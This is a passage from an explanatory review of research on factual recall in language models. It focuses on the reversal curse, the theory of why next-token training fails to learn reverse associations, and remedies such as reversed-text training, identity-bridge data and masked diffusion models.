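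Behnia and colleagues gave a model the input and output token representations of another model that had trained on varied data. The rest of the network could then learn to recall pairs in new sequences, even from the data with little variety. The architecture therefore allowed a good solution, and the earlier models failed because the poor data had led training to the wrong one.

### How many wordings fine-tuning must cover

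Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, mathematically analyzed when fine-tuning a simplified network on questions about some facts lets it answer questions about others. In their model, pretraining stores each fact under the particular wordings that expressed it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning connects the question format to those wordings, so the fine-tuning data must cover enough of them but need not include every fact.

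Suppose there are R possible wordings, each fact appears in K of them, and fine-tuning covers N facts. Extraction becomes easier as N and K grow and harder as R grows. If N × K is not large compared with R, the model can fail to extract some of the facts it has stored.

For example, take 50 wordings and fine-tuning questions about 20 facts. If each fact appeared in one randomly chosen wording, the questions would cover about 17 of the 50 on average:

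50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 17

If each fact appeared in five, they would cover about 44:

50 × (1 − 0.90²⁰) ≈ 44

Experiments with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B on data from PopQA, a set of questions about real facts, followed the predicted trends.

This theory does not explain the original failure. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on 50,000 people and had only about 50 wordings per attribute, so the questions covered practically all the wordings, but accuracy was still 9.7 percent. In Xu and Chen's simplified sentences, the answer comes right after the subject and the relation, with no other attributes in between that the model could tie it to. Poor coverage and misplaced associations are therefore separate reasons why a stored fact can be hard to extract.

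### From invented biographies to web text

Web pages usually repeat a well-known fact in different words, in different orders and next to different information. Allen-Zhu and Li give this as the reason large commercial models can answer so many questions despite the failure in their experiment. The condition with one biography is more relevant to facts that appear in a single document, or in many identical copies of it. For important facts of this kind, they recommend rewriting the documents before pretraining. A small model can do the rewriting because it doesn't need to know the facts itself.

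In the invented data, all attributes except the employer's city are independent of each other, while real people often study and work near where they were born. A real biography therefore offers even more ways to predict an attribute without using the name. But real text also contains questions, lists and passing mentions that connect names and facts directly.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, moved closer to real pretraining by starting from OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on natural text. They assigned an animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe "dax" Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. They trained the model on "dax" and "wug" statements about one group of people. Then they trained it on only the "dax" statements about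 new people and tested whether it could work out the "wug" statements.

The model did well if the facts came before their implications in the first round of training, or if the two were mixed, but much worse if all the implications came first. It had memorized the training statements equally well in each case. Feng and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

They propose that a model which already stores a fact can learn to use it to predict its implication, whereas a model trained on the implication first can only memorize it. To test this, they trained a model on facts and then on their implications, and added the weight change from the second stage to a copy of the model that had learned different facts. The correct implications of those different facts rose from an average rank of 9.1 among the possible answers to 1.1, where 0 is best. When the weight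 change came from a model trained on the implications without first learning the facts, the rank improved only to 8.4. The transferred weight change therefore contained a partly general method for using stored facts, along with some memorized answers.

The models' starting points probably explain why this result differs from the failure to extract facts from single biographies, where the facts also came before the questions. OLMo-7B had already learned from varied text to connect facts with names, and each "dax" statement contained only a name and a city. The small GPT-2 models were trained from scratch and learned associations that bypassed the name. Later questions can teach a model to use a link from the name to the fact only if that link already exists.

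Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether the way a model stores real facts affects what it can do with them. They used 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights and 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent. For each relation, they replaced the answers with arbitrary labels, so the answer for every place in Europe might become "crab" and for every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned each model on the labels for some places without revealing the rule. A model that learns the label "crab" for Paris should also give it to Munich if it can use its knowledge that both are in Europe.

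Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the hidden state at the subject's name. Within each model, relations with higher probe accuracy also transferred better to new places, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. The model's accuracy at recalling the original facts predicted transfer less well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Probe accuracy still predicted transfer after they controlled for recall, the number of answers and examples, and how often the subjects appeared in a large body of pretraining text.

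This evidence from real facts in current models supports the view that a fact is more useful when the model can read it directly from the name. It does not show that varied wording in web text causes models to store facts this way, because the study compared existing relations and did not change the pretraining text. The clearest test would be to pretrain a larger model on natural text while controlling how many ways the text states each fact.

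Recall also developed gradually during the ordinary pretraining of OLMo-7B. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) examined 40 snapshots of the model, taken between 20 billion and 838 billion training tokens, and the finished model. For facts whose answer is a name, the first token of the right answer was among the model's ten most likely predictions fairly early, but the model still had to learn to rank it first. Incomplete learning of this ranking could produce the near misses that Sok and colleagues corrected by supplying the answer's first token.

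## Evidence that facts learned in one direction fail in the other

Every question in the biography experiments gave a person's name and asked for an attribute. The experiments did not test whether a model could retrieve the name when given the attribute.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one they were trained on. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may correctly say who Tereshkova was but be unable to say who the first woman in space was. They used the term "reversal curse" to mean that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn to answer with A when given B. They predicted this failure only when the training text never puts the description first. That is hard to establish for a famous cosmonaut, so their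 main experiment used invented people.

### Invented names and descriptions

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate fictional names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models on three groups of 30 facts. One group always put the name first, and another always put the description first. The third stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be stated either way. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order, which made 3,600 short documents.

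The test used ten new wordings for each fact in the first two groups. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion weights:

| Order in the training text | Correct on direct questions (%) | Correct on reverse questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 percent is low partly because the answer had to match exactly, and a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The two groups differed only in whether the name or the description came first in training. When given a name, the model produced the description half the time in the first group and almost never in the second, and the pattern was the opposite when it was given a description. The reverse scores therefore cannot be explained by names or descriptions being poor cues in general.

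A model that scores zero could still weakly associate a description with the right name. That name might be its second or tenth choice, like the near misses that Sok and colleagues corrected by supplying a first token. Berglund and colleagues gave the models the descriptions from the name-first group and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They tested 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes, and found no significant difference in any of them. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one. The right name had the lower average in 11 of the 12 runs, but these runs all used the same facts and are not independent evidence.

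So training had left no detectable link from the description to the name, and "lost key" would be a misleading description of this failure.

Berglund and colleagues also tried to get models to answer the reverse questions. They tested 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3, repeated the experiment with Llama-7B, and enlarged the data to 40,000 documents with 100 wordings per fact. With the larger data, the smallest GPT-3 correctly answered 99.9 percent of the direct questions about the description-first facts and none of the reverse ones. More wordings had made facts easier to extract in the biography experiments, but here all the wordings of a fact kept the same order, and the added variety did not help with reverse questions.

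In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on the same name-first data. Llama-7B correctly answered 67 percent of the direct questions and Llama-13B 59 percent, but neither model answered any of the reverse questions correctly.

### The same fact in the prompt

As a control, Berglund and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could reverse a statement given in the prompt, in case it had failed only because it could not work out that "Daphne Barrington is the director" answers the question of who the director is. They gave it three worked examples first. Three of the four model sizes scored 100 percent in both directions, and the smallest scored 100 percent in one and 96.7 percent in the other.

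In the control, the models get the fact from the prompt instead of their weights. This rules out the possibility that they cannot parse the statement, understand the reversed question or write out an invented name. Instead, they fail to retrieve the name from their weights when the prompt contains only the description.

However, this is a weak test of logic. The statement in the prompt contains one name and one description, and the worked examples show what to do with them, so a model could succeed by copying the right piece of text.

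### Statements that cannot be reversed

Many sentences of the form "A is B" do not imply "B is A". One commenter on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, defended the models' behavior as proper caution, because Socrates is a man but "man" does not mean Socrates. Other commenters replied that the word "the" in "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", another of the invented descriptions, signals that it refers to one person.

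The objection applies to some possible tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs the proper inverse of the relation, so that "is the parent of" becomes "is the child of". Swapping only A and B can penalize a model for correctly not reversing a statement. The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each is meant to fit exactly one person, which also addresses the concern that several people might match a description.

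When a commenter raised the ambiguity of "is", Berglund, Tong and colleagues gave a further answer in *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, an online post about the work. They argued that a model that was only uncertain whether the statement could be reversed should still assign the right name a somewhat higher probability than before. The comparison with random names showed no such increase.

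Their instruction experiment doesn't rely on sentences with "is". It used 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One version of the training data gave instructions in the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other used "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 pairs, the training data also showed the question followed by its answer. The models then had to answer the remaining 100 questions.

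The two instructions call for the same behavior, and both make clear which text is the answer. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights scored above 80 percent when the question came first in the instruction and below 7 percent when the answer came first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the few successes in the answer-first case to chance, because the answers in the training data were often related to the test questions.

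Another commenter on the post raised a version of the objection that is harder to answer. The commenter argued that people can reverse "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" because they know what composers are, and that a model that fails may lack that knowledge rather than a general ability to reverse. The instruction experiment doesn't settle this, because it doesn't involve composers or any other relation between people and things.

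Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated knowledge of a relation from the order of the names. They trained small models from scratch on invented families and friendships. Most of the training data stated relations both ways, so the models could learn that fathers have sons. For the test families, the data gave only one statement, such as "A is the father of B". Two of the possible questions are:

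- "Who is the son of A?" The answer is B. The model has to convert "father" into "son", but A still comes before B, as in training.
- "Who is the father of B?" The answer is A. The relation is the one in the training text, but the order is reversed.

With suitable training, the models correctly answered over 95 percent of questions that required the conversion but kept the order. They did far worse when the order changed, even on questions that only asked for the stated relation. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed a similar gap, even though "A is a friend of B" always implies "B is a friend of A". Failing to understand the relation is therefore not the main cause in these models. The text came from a few templates and covered little besides kinship and friendship, so the results could differ for other relations.

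Showing a model that a relation is reversible does not help either. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained one model from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts, showing it 19,800 in both directions and the other 200 in only one. After ordinary next-token training, its accuracy on the reversals of those 200 was still near zero. The result was the same for Gemma 3 4B on three other datasets, including the invented celebrities and nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

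### Celebrities and their parents

To test for the effect in real knowledge, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It named 79 percent of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. It named the celebrity for only 33 percent of the pairs, even though they counted a pair as correct if one of ten attempts succeeded.

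The widely quoted rates of 79 and 33 percent cover different sets of questions. The 33 percent covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the gap on those pairs is 100 percent against 33 by construction. But selecting pairs this way favors questions that ask for the parent, just as selecting pairs for which GPT-4 could name the famous child would have favored the reverse questions.

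In the experiment's best-known example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is a poor example because Pfeiffer has gone by different names and GPT-4 sometimes answers correctly with another prompt. Berglund and colleagues later agreed that they should have chosen a different case. They recommend testing less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht, because a shared surname could help a model guess.

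Several other explanations are possible for GPT-4's failures:

- GPT-4's later training may have taught it to withhold information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore also tested Llama-1 models without such training, and all of them were much better at naming the parent than the child.
- A parent may have several children. The question asked for any child, and the ten attempts gave the model a chance to name the celebrity as well as a sibling. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a model that strongly prefers one sibling could give that name every time.
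- Several people may share the parent's name. Nothing in the celebrity experiment excludes this, whereas the invented names avoid it.

The most important doubt is that the two directions are not equally common in web text. Pages about Tom Cruise may mention his mother, but few pages start with her and then mention him. Berglund and colleagues propose this imbalance as the reason for the gap. It supports their account, because the shortage of parent-first text would not matter if models learned both directions from celebrity-first text.

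A rarely mentioned name may also be a weak cue in any order, because the model has learned little about it. A failure on the celebrity questions could therefore result from a weak cue or from a fact learned in only one direction, and nobody outside OpenAI could check what GPT-4's training data contained. The tests with invented facts can distinguish these explanations, since the names and descriptions appeared equally often in training and each worked as a cue when it came first.

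### Fine-tuning and pretraining

The controlled result might still be specific to fine-tuning. A commenter on the post by Berglund and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 had already learned to treat unfamiliar names as unknown people, and that brief fine-tuning could not overcome this. The commenter expected the order in which a fact is stated to matter less if the model learned the same facts in pretraining.

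The evidence since then goes against that prediction. Allen-Zhu and Li, in a companion to their study of extraction, found that models trained from scratch failed completely to reverse facts. Zhu and colleagues and Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained models from scratch, and these had trouble with reversed order too. Roger Grosse and others at Anthropic studied larger models, with up to 52 billion weights, and estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's output. Berglund and colleagues report that, in these estimates, examples in the same order as the test had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. The estimates rest on approximations, but they concern real pretraining.

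In the same discussion, one reported counterexample came from fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on an invented fact about Tom Cruise. The model could then sometimes produce his name from the description, but this did not work with an invented name. Because the experiment used only one famous person, the training may have made "Tom Cruise" a more likely answer to any question. A proper test would train on facts about many famous people and check whether each description makes the right name more likely than the others.

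### The gap in current models

In WikiProfile, the gap for real facts is modest. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalls 82.9 percent of its stored facts on direct questions and 74 percent on reverse ones. Of the 13 models, all but Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on reverse questions. With thinking, GPT-5's gap shrinks from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues removed questions with several possible answers, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

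The near-zero reverse accuracy in the controlled experiments is compatible with the 9-point gap on WikiProfile because the models saw different text. The controlled experiments exclude text that states the facts in the opposite order. WikiProfile takes its labels from one Wikipedia passage, and other pages, such as a history of the Boardwalk club, may state the same fact the other way around.

A controlled experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this explanation. Their data included people's jobs in both orders, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A". The same kind of model that did poorly at reversing family relations answered questions about jobs almost equally well in both directions.

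A rough calculation shows what the explanation would require. Suppose that GPT-5 never answers a reverse question about a fact it saw in only one order, and that it recalls facts it saw in both orders equally well in either direction. About 89 percent of its stored WikiProfile facts would then have to be of the second kind:

74 / 82.9 ≈ 0.89

For GPT-4 on the celebrity questions, the corresponding share is about a third. Both figures are plausible, since the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles contain widely repeated facts and few people write about actors' parents. Lucky guesses and inference from other facts would reduce the required shares. The difference between a third and 89 percent does not measure progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because the questions and scoring were so different.

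Nobody has yet confirmed the explanation by counting how often a large commercial model's training data state each fact in each direction. For open models, Berglund and colleagues suggest searching the training data for facts that appear in only one direction and testing the model on those. If the explanation is right, the gap should be much larger for these facts than for WikiProfile as a whole.

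The controlled experiments from 2026 used small models, and WikiProfile's results do not cover the newest large ones. A small average gap on Wikipedia facts is also weak evidence about facts that few people have written about. In the discussion of their post, Berglund and colleagues expected the reversal curse to have little effect on most everyday uses. They thought it could be a problem for scientific research, where an important finding may be too recent or too neglected to have appeared in both orders.

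## Why the reverse direction is not learned, and training methods that add it

Next-token training scores a model only on how well it predicts each token from the tokens before it. Take the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and write A for the name and B for the description. Leaving out the linking words, the loss (the error that training reduces) is:

loss = −log p(A) − log p(B | A)

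The first term of the loss falls when the model gives the name a higher probability at the start of a sentence, and the second falls when it gives the description a higher probability after the name. The reverse question depends on p(A | B), the probability of the name given the description, which does not appear in the loss. Lv and colleagues proposed this absence as a cause of the reversal curse.

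By the rules of probability, p(A | B) follows from the other quantities:

p(A | B) = p(A) × p(B | A) / p(B)

If a model has seen two facts equally often, each linking a different name (A) to a different description (B), then for either fact p(A) and p(B) are both 1/2 and p(B | A) is 1, so p(A | B) must also be 1. But a network doesn't do this calculation when it answers a question. It runs the description through its weights and outputs whatever they associate with it. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can learn the joint probability of a name and a description as p(A) × p(B | A) without learning it as p(B) × p(A | B).

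But both directions use the same weights, so raising p(B | A) could also raise p(A | B). Whether it does depends on how the network stores associations.

### A toy model with two facts

Suppose a model stores associations in a table, with a column for each input and a row for each output. It has to learn two facts, that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* and that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. All scores start at zero, so each of the four outputs has a probability of 25 percent. A training step with a learning rate of 1 adds 1 − p to the score of the right output and subtracts p from each of the others, where p is the output's current probability. After one step on each fact, the table looks like this:

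| Output | Input: Barrington | Input: Hawthorne | Input: *Journey* | Input: *Melodies* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hawthorne | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| *Journey* | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| *Melodies* | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of *Journey* given Barrington has risen from 25 to 48 percent, and more training pushes it toward 100. The two right-hand columns never change, because no training example uses a description as the input. The reverse block at the top right therefore stays at zero, so the model can only guess who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

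Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer whose weights start at zero does not learn the reverse of a pair it was trained on in only one direction. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never exceeds 1/M in the reverse direction, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the model does no better there than a random guess. This holds even if the training data include many other pairs in both directions.

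They also trained a 24-layer model in the style of GPT-2 on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. It learned the training sequences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the missing directions. Its scores from one token to another showed the same pattern as the toy table, with values near zero for the missing directions.

A model trained with a loss that treated both directions alike would learn the reverse direction. But Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out that training this way on "John is tall" might also teach the model to write "tall is John".

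### The identity bridge

Transformers compute such a table as a product of matrices instead of storing it directly, so an update for one input can change the scores for another. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, studied a one-layer model with this structure. They proved that training on forward facts alone still fails, because the model gives every name the same score when asked the reverse question. But training can succeed if the data also include statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These statements, which they call an identity bridge, add no information about who is related to whom.

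The proof depends on which solution training finds. Many tables fit the data, and gradient descent on a product of two matrices tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when a few shared patterns can produce the whole matrix. A simplified version of the toy table shows the effect. It leaves out the relation words, which tell the model whether to output a name or a description, and sets every trained association to 1:

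| Output | Input: Barrington | Input: Hawthorne | Input: *Journey* | Input: *Melodies* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington | 1 | 0 | r | 0 |
| Hawthorne | 0 | 1 | 0 | r |
| *Journey* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Melodies* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The identity statements supply the 1s on the diagonal, and the forward facts supply the two at the bottom left. No training example determines r, the reverse association. For r between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is:

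2 × √(r² − 2r + 5)

The norm is 4.47 when r is 0 and 4 when r is 1, so the preferred solution includes the reverse association. When r is 1, the columns for Barrington and *Journey* are identical, so one pattern represents both. Without the identity statements, the diagonal is zero and the norm is 2 × (1 + r), which is smallest when r is 0. The exact solution in the proof has different numbers because it includes the relation words, but its reverse associations are also positive.

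In the model that Zhu, Huang and colleagues analyzed, identity statements would not help. Training on "*Journey* is *Journey*" would raise one score in that column and lower all the others equally, without favoring Barrington over Hawthorne. The two theorems therefore don't conflict. Models that read from left to right can avoid the reversal curse, but only with both the right data and a way for one association to influence another.

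The theorem by Ma and colleagues assumes that attention is fixed and gives equal weight to the name and the relation, that every name has its own independent vector, that the optimal solution is unique, and that training continues until the loss is low. Most importantly, it assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", and that the identity relation is zero. Ma and colleagues defend this as an idealization of what pretraining teaches, since differences between word vectors often represent relations. Even so, the model starts with the fact that the two relations are inverses already built in.

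In an experiment with a real model, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. The plain identity statements failed, so they reworded some of them. For each couple, the training data contained:

1. "The name of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Bob", repeated six times.
2. "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice".
3. "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob".

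On the test question "The wife of Bob is?", accuracy reached about 50 percent, compared with about zero after training on the forward facts alone. The training was meant to give "Alice's husband" and "Bob" similar internal representations, so that an answer learned for one would also work for the other. But the second question contains its own answer, and the model quickly learned to copy the name after "wife of", which produces "The wife of Bob is Bob". With the plain identity statements, it gave this wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

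The method's accuracy also depended heavily on name length and weight decay. It was nearly 100 percent when the names were one-token numbers, about 50 percent for two-token names and 10 percent for three-token names. It also ranged from 12 to 55 percent depending on the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small and so favors a low nuclear norm.

Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, tested identity-bridge data on real parents and children from the database Wikidata and found no benefit. An 8-billion-weight model that had learned who each child's parent was could name a child of a given parent in only 1.3 percent of cases with the identity-bridge data, and in 2.0 percent without it. One reason may be that real full names often have more than two tokens. Another may be that a parent can have several children, while each person in the artificial couples had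 exactly one partner.

### Training on reversed text

A more direct remedy is to put the description before the name in the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this automatically by training on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. They compared several ways of reversing it, illustrated here with the sentence about Daphne Barrington:

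| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse every word | Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne |
| Reverse the words but keep names intact | A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington |
| Reverse random segments | Through Time / director of A Journey / is the / Daphne Barrington |

A fourth method reverses tokens instead of words. In the random version, a special marker (shown here as a slash) separates the segments, and the split points change each time the model trains on the text. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but "Daphne Barrington" now comes after the film's title, so the loss includes p(A | B). Reversed text is a little like a second language, and the model has to transfer what it learns from it to ordinary sentences.

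This transfer depends on keeping names intact, because a model that has only seen "Barrington Daphne" after the description has not been trained to produce "Daphne Barrington" there. In a test with artificial names, reversing every word gave 96 percent accuracy on unseen reverse questions when names had two words, but 17 percent with three words and 2 percent with five. Preserving the names gave 100 percent at all three lengths. Reversing the order of random segments worked just as well if the segments could be at least as long as a name.

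Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on invented celebrities. When the name came first in training, accuracy on the reverse questions was zero after standard training, 90 percent with names kept intact and 99 percent with random segments. When the description came first, the reverse questions asked for a whole description, and accuracy was 6 percent with names kept intact and 70 percent with random segments. Keeping only names intact can scramble descriptions, which are longer than names and are not all single entities.

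Reversal can also create the same problem that made facts hard to extract in the biography experiments. Models pretrained on biographies reversed with names intact could name 99 percent of people when given all six attributes, but almost nobody from a birth date alone, because the name came after all the attributes. For one attribute to be enough, the reversed texts would probably have to be varied too.

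In a more realistic test, Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4-billion-weight models on up to a trillion tokens of text in each direction. They asked the models to name celebrities given their parents, and counted a question as correct if any of ten attempts was right. With the same amount of computation, the score rose from 3.9 percent with standard training to 10.4 percent when part of the data was reversed with names kept intact. Average performance on nine standard benchmarks fell slightly, from 49.4 percent to 47.6, or to 48.8 with random-segment reversal. A standard model trained on the same text only once scored 47.5, so reversal does little harm to benchmark performance when a developer has more computing power than text. However, 10.4 percent after ten attempts is still low, and these small models also did poorly in the usual direction.

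### Predicting hidden words

A model can also learn the reverse direction without reversed text if it is trained to predict a hidden name from the description. Lv and colleagues compared this method with next-token training on the same invented celebrities. They used GLM, a family of models that can learn to fill in hidden text using the words on both sides. Reverse accuracy was zero after next-token training, but training to fill in hidden text raised it to 88 percent for the 2-billion-weight version and 74 percent for the 10-billion-weight version.

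They also adapted the method to Llama, which normally uses only earlier tokens. During fine-tuning, they let each position use the tokens on both sides, adjusted the position signals to allow this, and masked 15 percent of the tokens for the model to predict. About half of the training steps still used ordinary next-token prediction, and at test time the model worked from left to right as usual. Reverse accuracy rose from zero to 68 percent for Llama-7B and 72 percent for the 13B model. But when the training text gave the description first and the model had to produce it from the name, the method did not noticeably increase correct answers, although the model did assign the right description a higher probability.

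Kitouni and colleagues found that simple bidirectional training, which gives the model access to words on both sides, did not solve the problem. Larger models and reversed tokens did not solve it either, but objectives that do not favor any prediction order worked much better. One likely reason simple bidirectional training fails is the same shortcut as in the biography experiments. The model can fill in a hidden part of a name from the rest of the name, so it has to use the description only when the whole name is hidden.

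### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models use masking in generation as well as in training. They start with a fully masked text and fill it in over several steps, in a flexible order. In training, anywhere from none to all of a text's tokens are masked, so the whole name is sometimes hidden while the description remains visible.

This training teaches a model to fill the blank in "\_\_ is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The reverse question puts the blank after the description, in a position where that name never appeared in training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* therefore argues that the training objective alone cannot explain the improvement. In the paper's one-layer model, the description B adds the following amount to the score of the name A:

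attention from the blank to B × stored association from B to A

Next-token training leaves the entry for this association at zero in the toy table, and filling in the first blank during training raises it. The stored association does not depend on position, which affects only the attention. If the model also attends to the description when the blank comes after it, the same association supplies the answer. The paper proves that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated for common ways of encoding position. For RoPE, the method in most current models, the proof needs an assumption about how the vectors used to compute the scores vary together.

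Small experiments fit this explanation. One-layer models learned pairs of letters, always with the lowercase letter before its uppercase partner, and then had to recover the lowercase letter when it came second. The diffusion model succeeded in 34 to 56 percent of cases, depending on sequence length, while a left-to-right model never did. When only the position encoding changed, reverse accuracy on ten-token sequences was 12 percent if position affected the stored content itself, 43 percent with RoPE and almost 100 percent with ALiBi, which only adds a distance penalty to the attention score.

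Fine-tuning LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on parent-child statements in one order steadily raised the probability of the right name in the other order, but that probability stayed below the one in the trained order. The theory covers one layer and doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" and "child" are inverse relations.

Other results show less transfer. Seo and Lim trained a 4-billion-weight diffusion model on their real parent-child facts with varying numbers of hidden tokens, and it named a correct child for only 1.8 percent of the parents. When they trained the same kind of model on the correct reverse answers, it reproduced 92 percent of them. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between an architecture that can represent the reverse association and weights from which the reverse question can retrieve it. The paper lists three possible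 causes of the remaining failures: names split into several tokens, uneven data, and weak overlap between the two questions' internal representations.

### Inferring the reverse or storing it twice

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether hiding words teaches a model to reverse facts or simply gives it a second set of associations. They compared ordinary masked training with a version for left-to-right models, in which a copy of the sentence with hidden words comes before the complete sentence. The model has to predict the complete sentence and can use the masked copy as a clue. The test facts appeared in only one order, with the source first and the target second. These are the accuracies when the models had to name the source from the target:

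| Dataset | Masked training (%) | Masked copy, then full sentence (%) | Source never hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial three-token facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

For nonsense words and celebrities, the first two columns also compare different models, BERT-Large and Gemma 3 4B, so the training method may not be the only reason for the gap. The last column is more informative. There, training hid other words but always left the source visible, so the model never had to predict the source from the target, and reverse accuracy fell to zero. Similarly, in the forward direction, a masked model that was always given the target and never had to predict it could not produce it afterward, even in the original sentence order.

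After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the successful models did not answer "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. They had therefore learned which relation made "femp" the right answer, rather than just associating the two words.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared activity in the MLPs at the position of the answer. If both directions used one shared representation, a fact and its reverse should look more alike than unrelated facts do, but they were far apart in both kinds of model. The researchers also subtracted the activity for each reversed fact from the activity for the original, and trained a linear probe to tell these differences from the differences between separate facts. In the left-to-right model, the probe could not tell the reversal differences from differences between unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mainly confused them with differences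 between facts about the same source. The probe therefore found no distinctive "reverse this fact" operation in either model.

This suggests two separate entries for each fact, but it does not rule out a nonlinear link between them. The distance measurements also covered only 20 facts, at a point where the model was about to output different words for the two directions, so some distance would be expected even if both answers came from shared storage elsewhere in the network. The zeros in the table are stronger evidence, because they show that the reverse answer depended on practice at predicting the source. The theory of masked diffusion is also compatible with two entries. In that theory, both positions of the blank share one association from the description to the name, but the association from the name to the description is separate.

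A model can infer some reverse facts under other training conditions. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) trained small models on artificial worlds of 1,024 states, where a move "left" always undoes a move "right". The training data left out some moves that the models could work out from the opposite move. The models got almost none of these missing moves right when the training sequences showed the state after every move, but at least 93 percent right when the sequences hid the intermediate states.

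When an intermediate state is hidden, the model has to compute the first move internally and start the second from the result. This encourages it to represent a state the same way whether it reads the state or computes it. If going left and then right returns to the start from enough states in training, the model can learn that the two operations cancel in general and apply this to a move it has never seen. When every state is visible, the model can learn each move separately.

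The effect was weaker in fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion weights. Training on sentences that skipped the intermediate person gave 45 percent accuracy on missing facts about successors and predecessors. Training on sentences that named everyone gave about 1 percent on average across these facts and a set about grandparents. The method failed for parents and children, because going from a child to a parent and back to a child may lead to a sibling. In a simulated family tree, accuracy was 99 percent when every parent had one child, 63 percent when a tenth of parents had two, and 3 percent or less when at least three-quarters had two.

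Reverse training and masked prediction probably make a model store the reverse as a second association, while Detkov and Thomson provide the clearest case of a model inferring the reverse. The identity bridge may also involve inference, since its data never state the reverse fact, but it has worked only with short names and one-to-one pairs. For a rare fact that appears in one document, training on other facts in both directions is unlikely to be enough. Reversing or masking the document itself is safer, because the model then has to predict the name from the description.

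## Recognizing an answer the model cannot produce

A multiple-choice question requires less of a language model than an open one. A model can name Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk only if it ranks the first token of "Oasis" above every other token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000. If the question lists Oasis among four options, the model only has to rank it above the other three.

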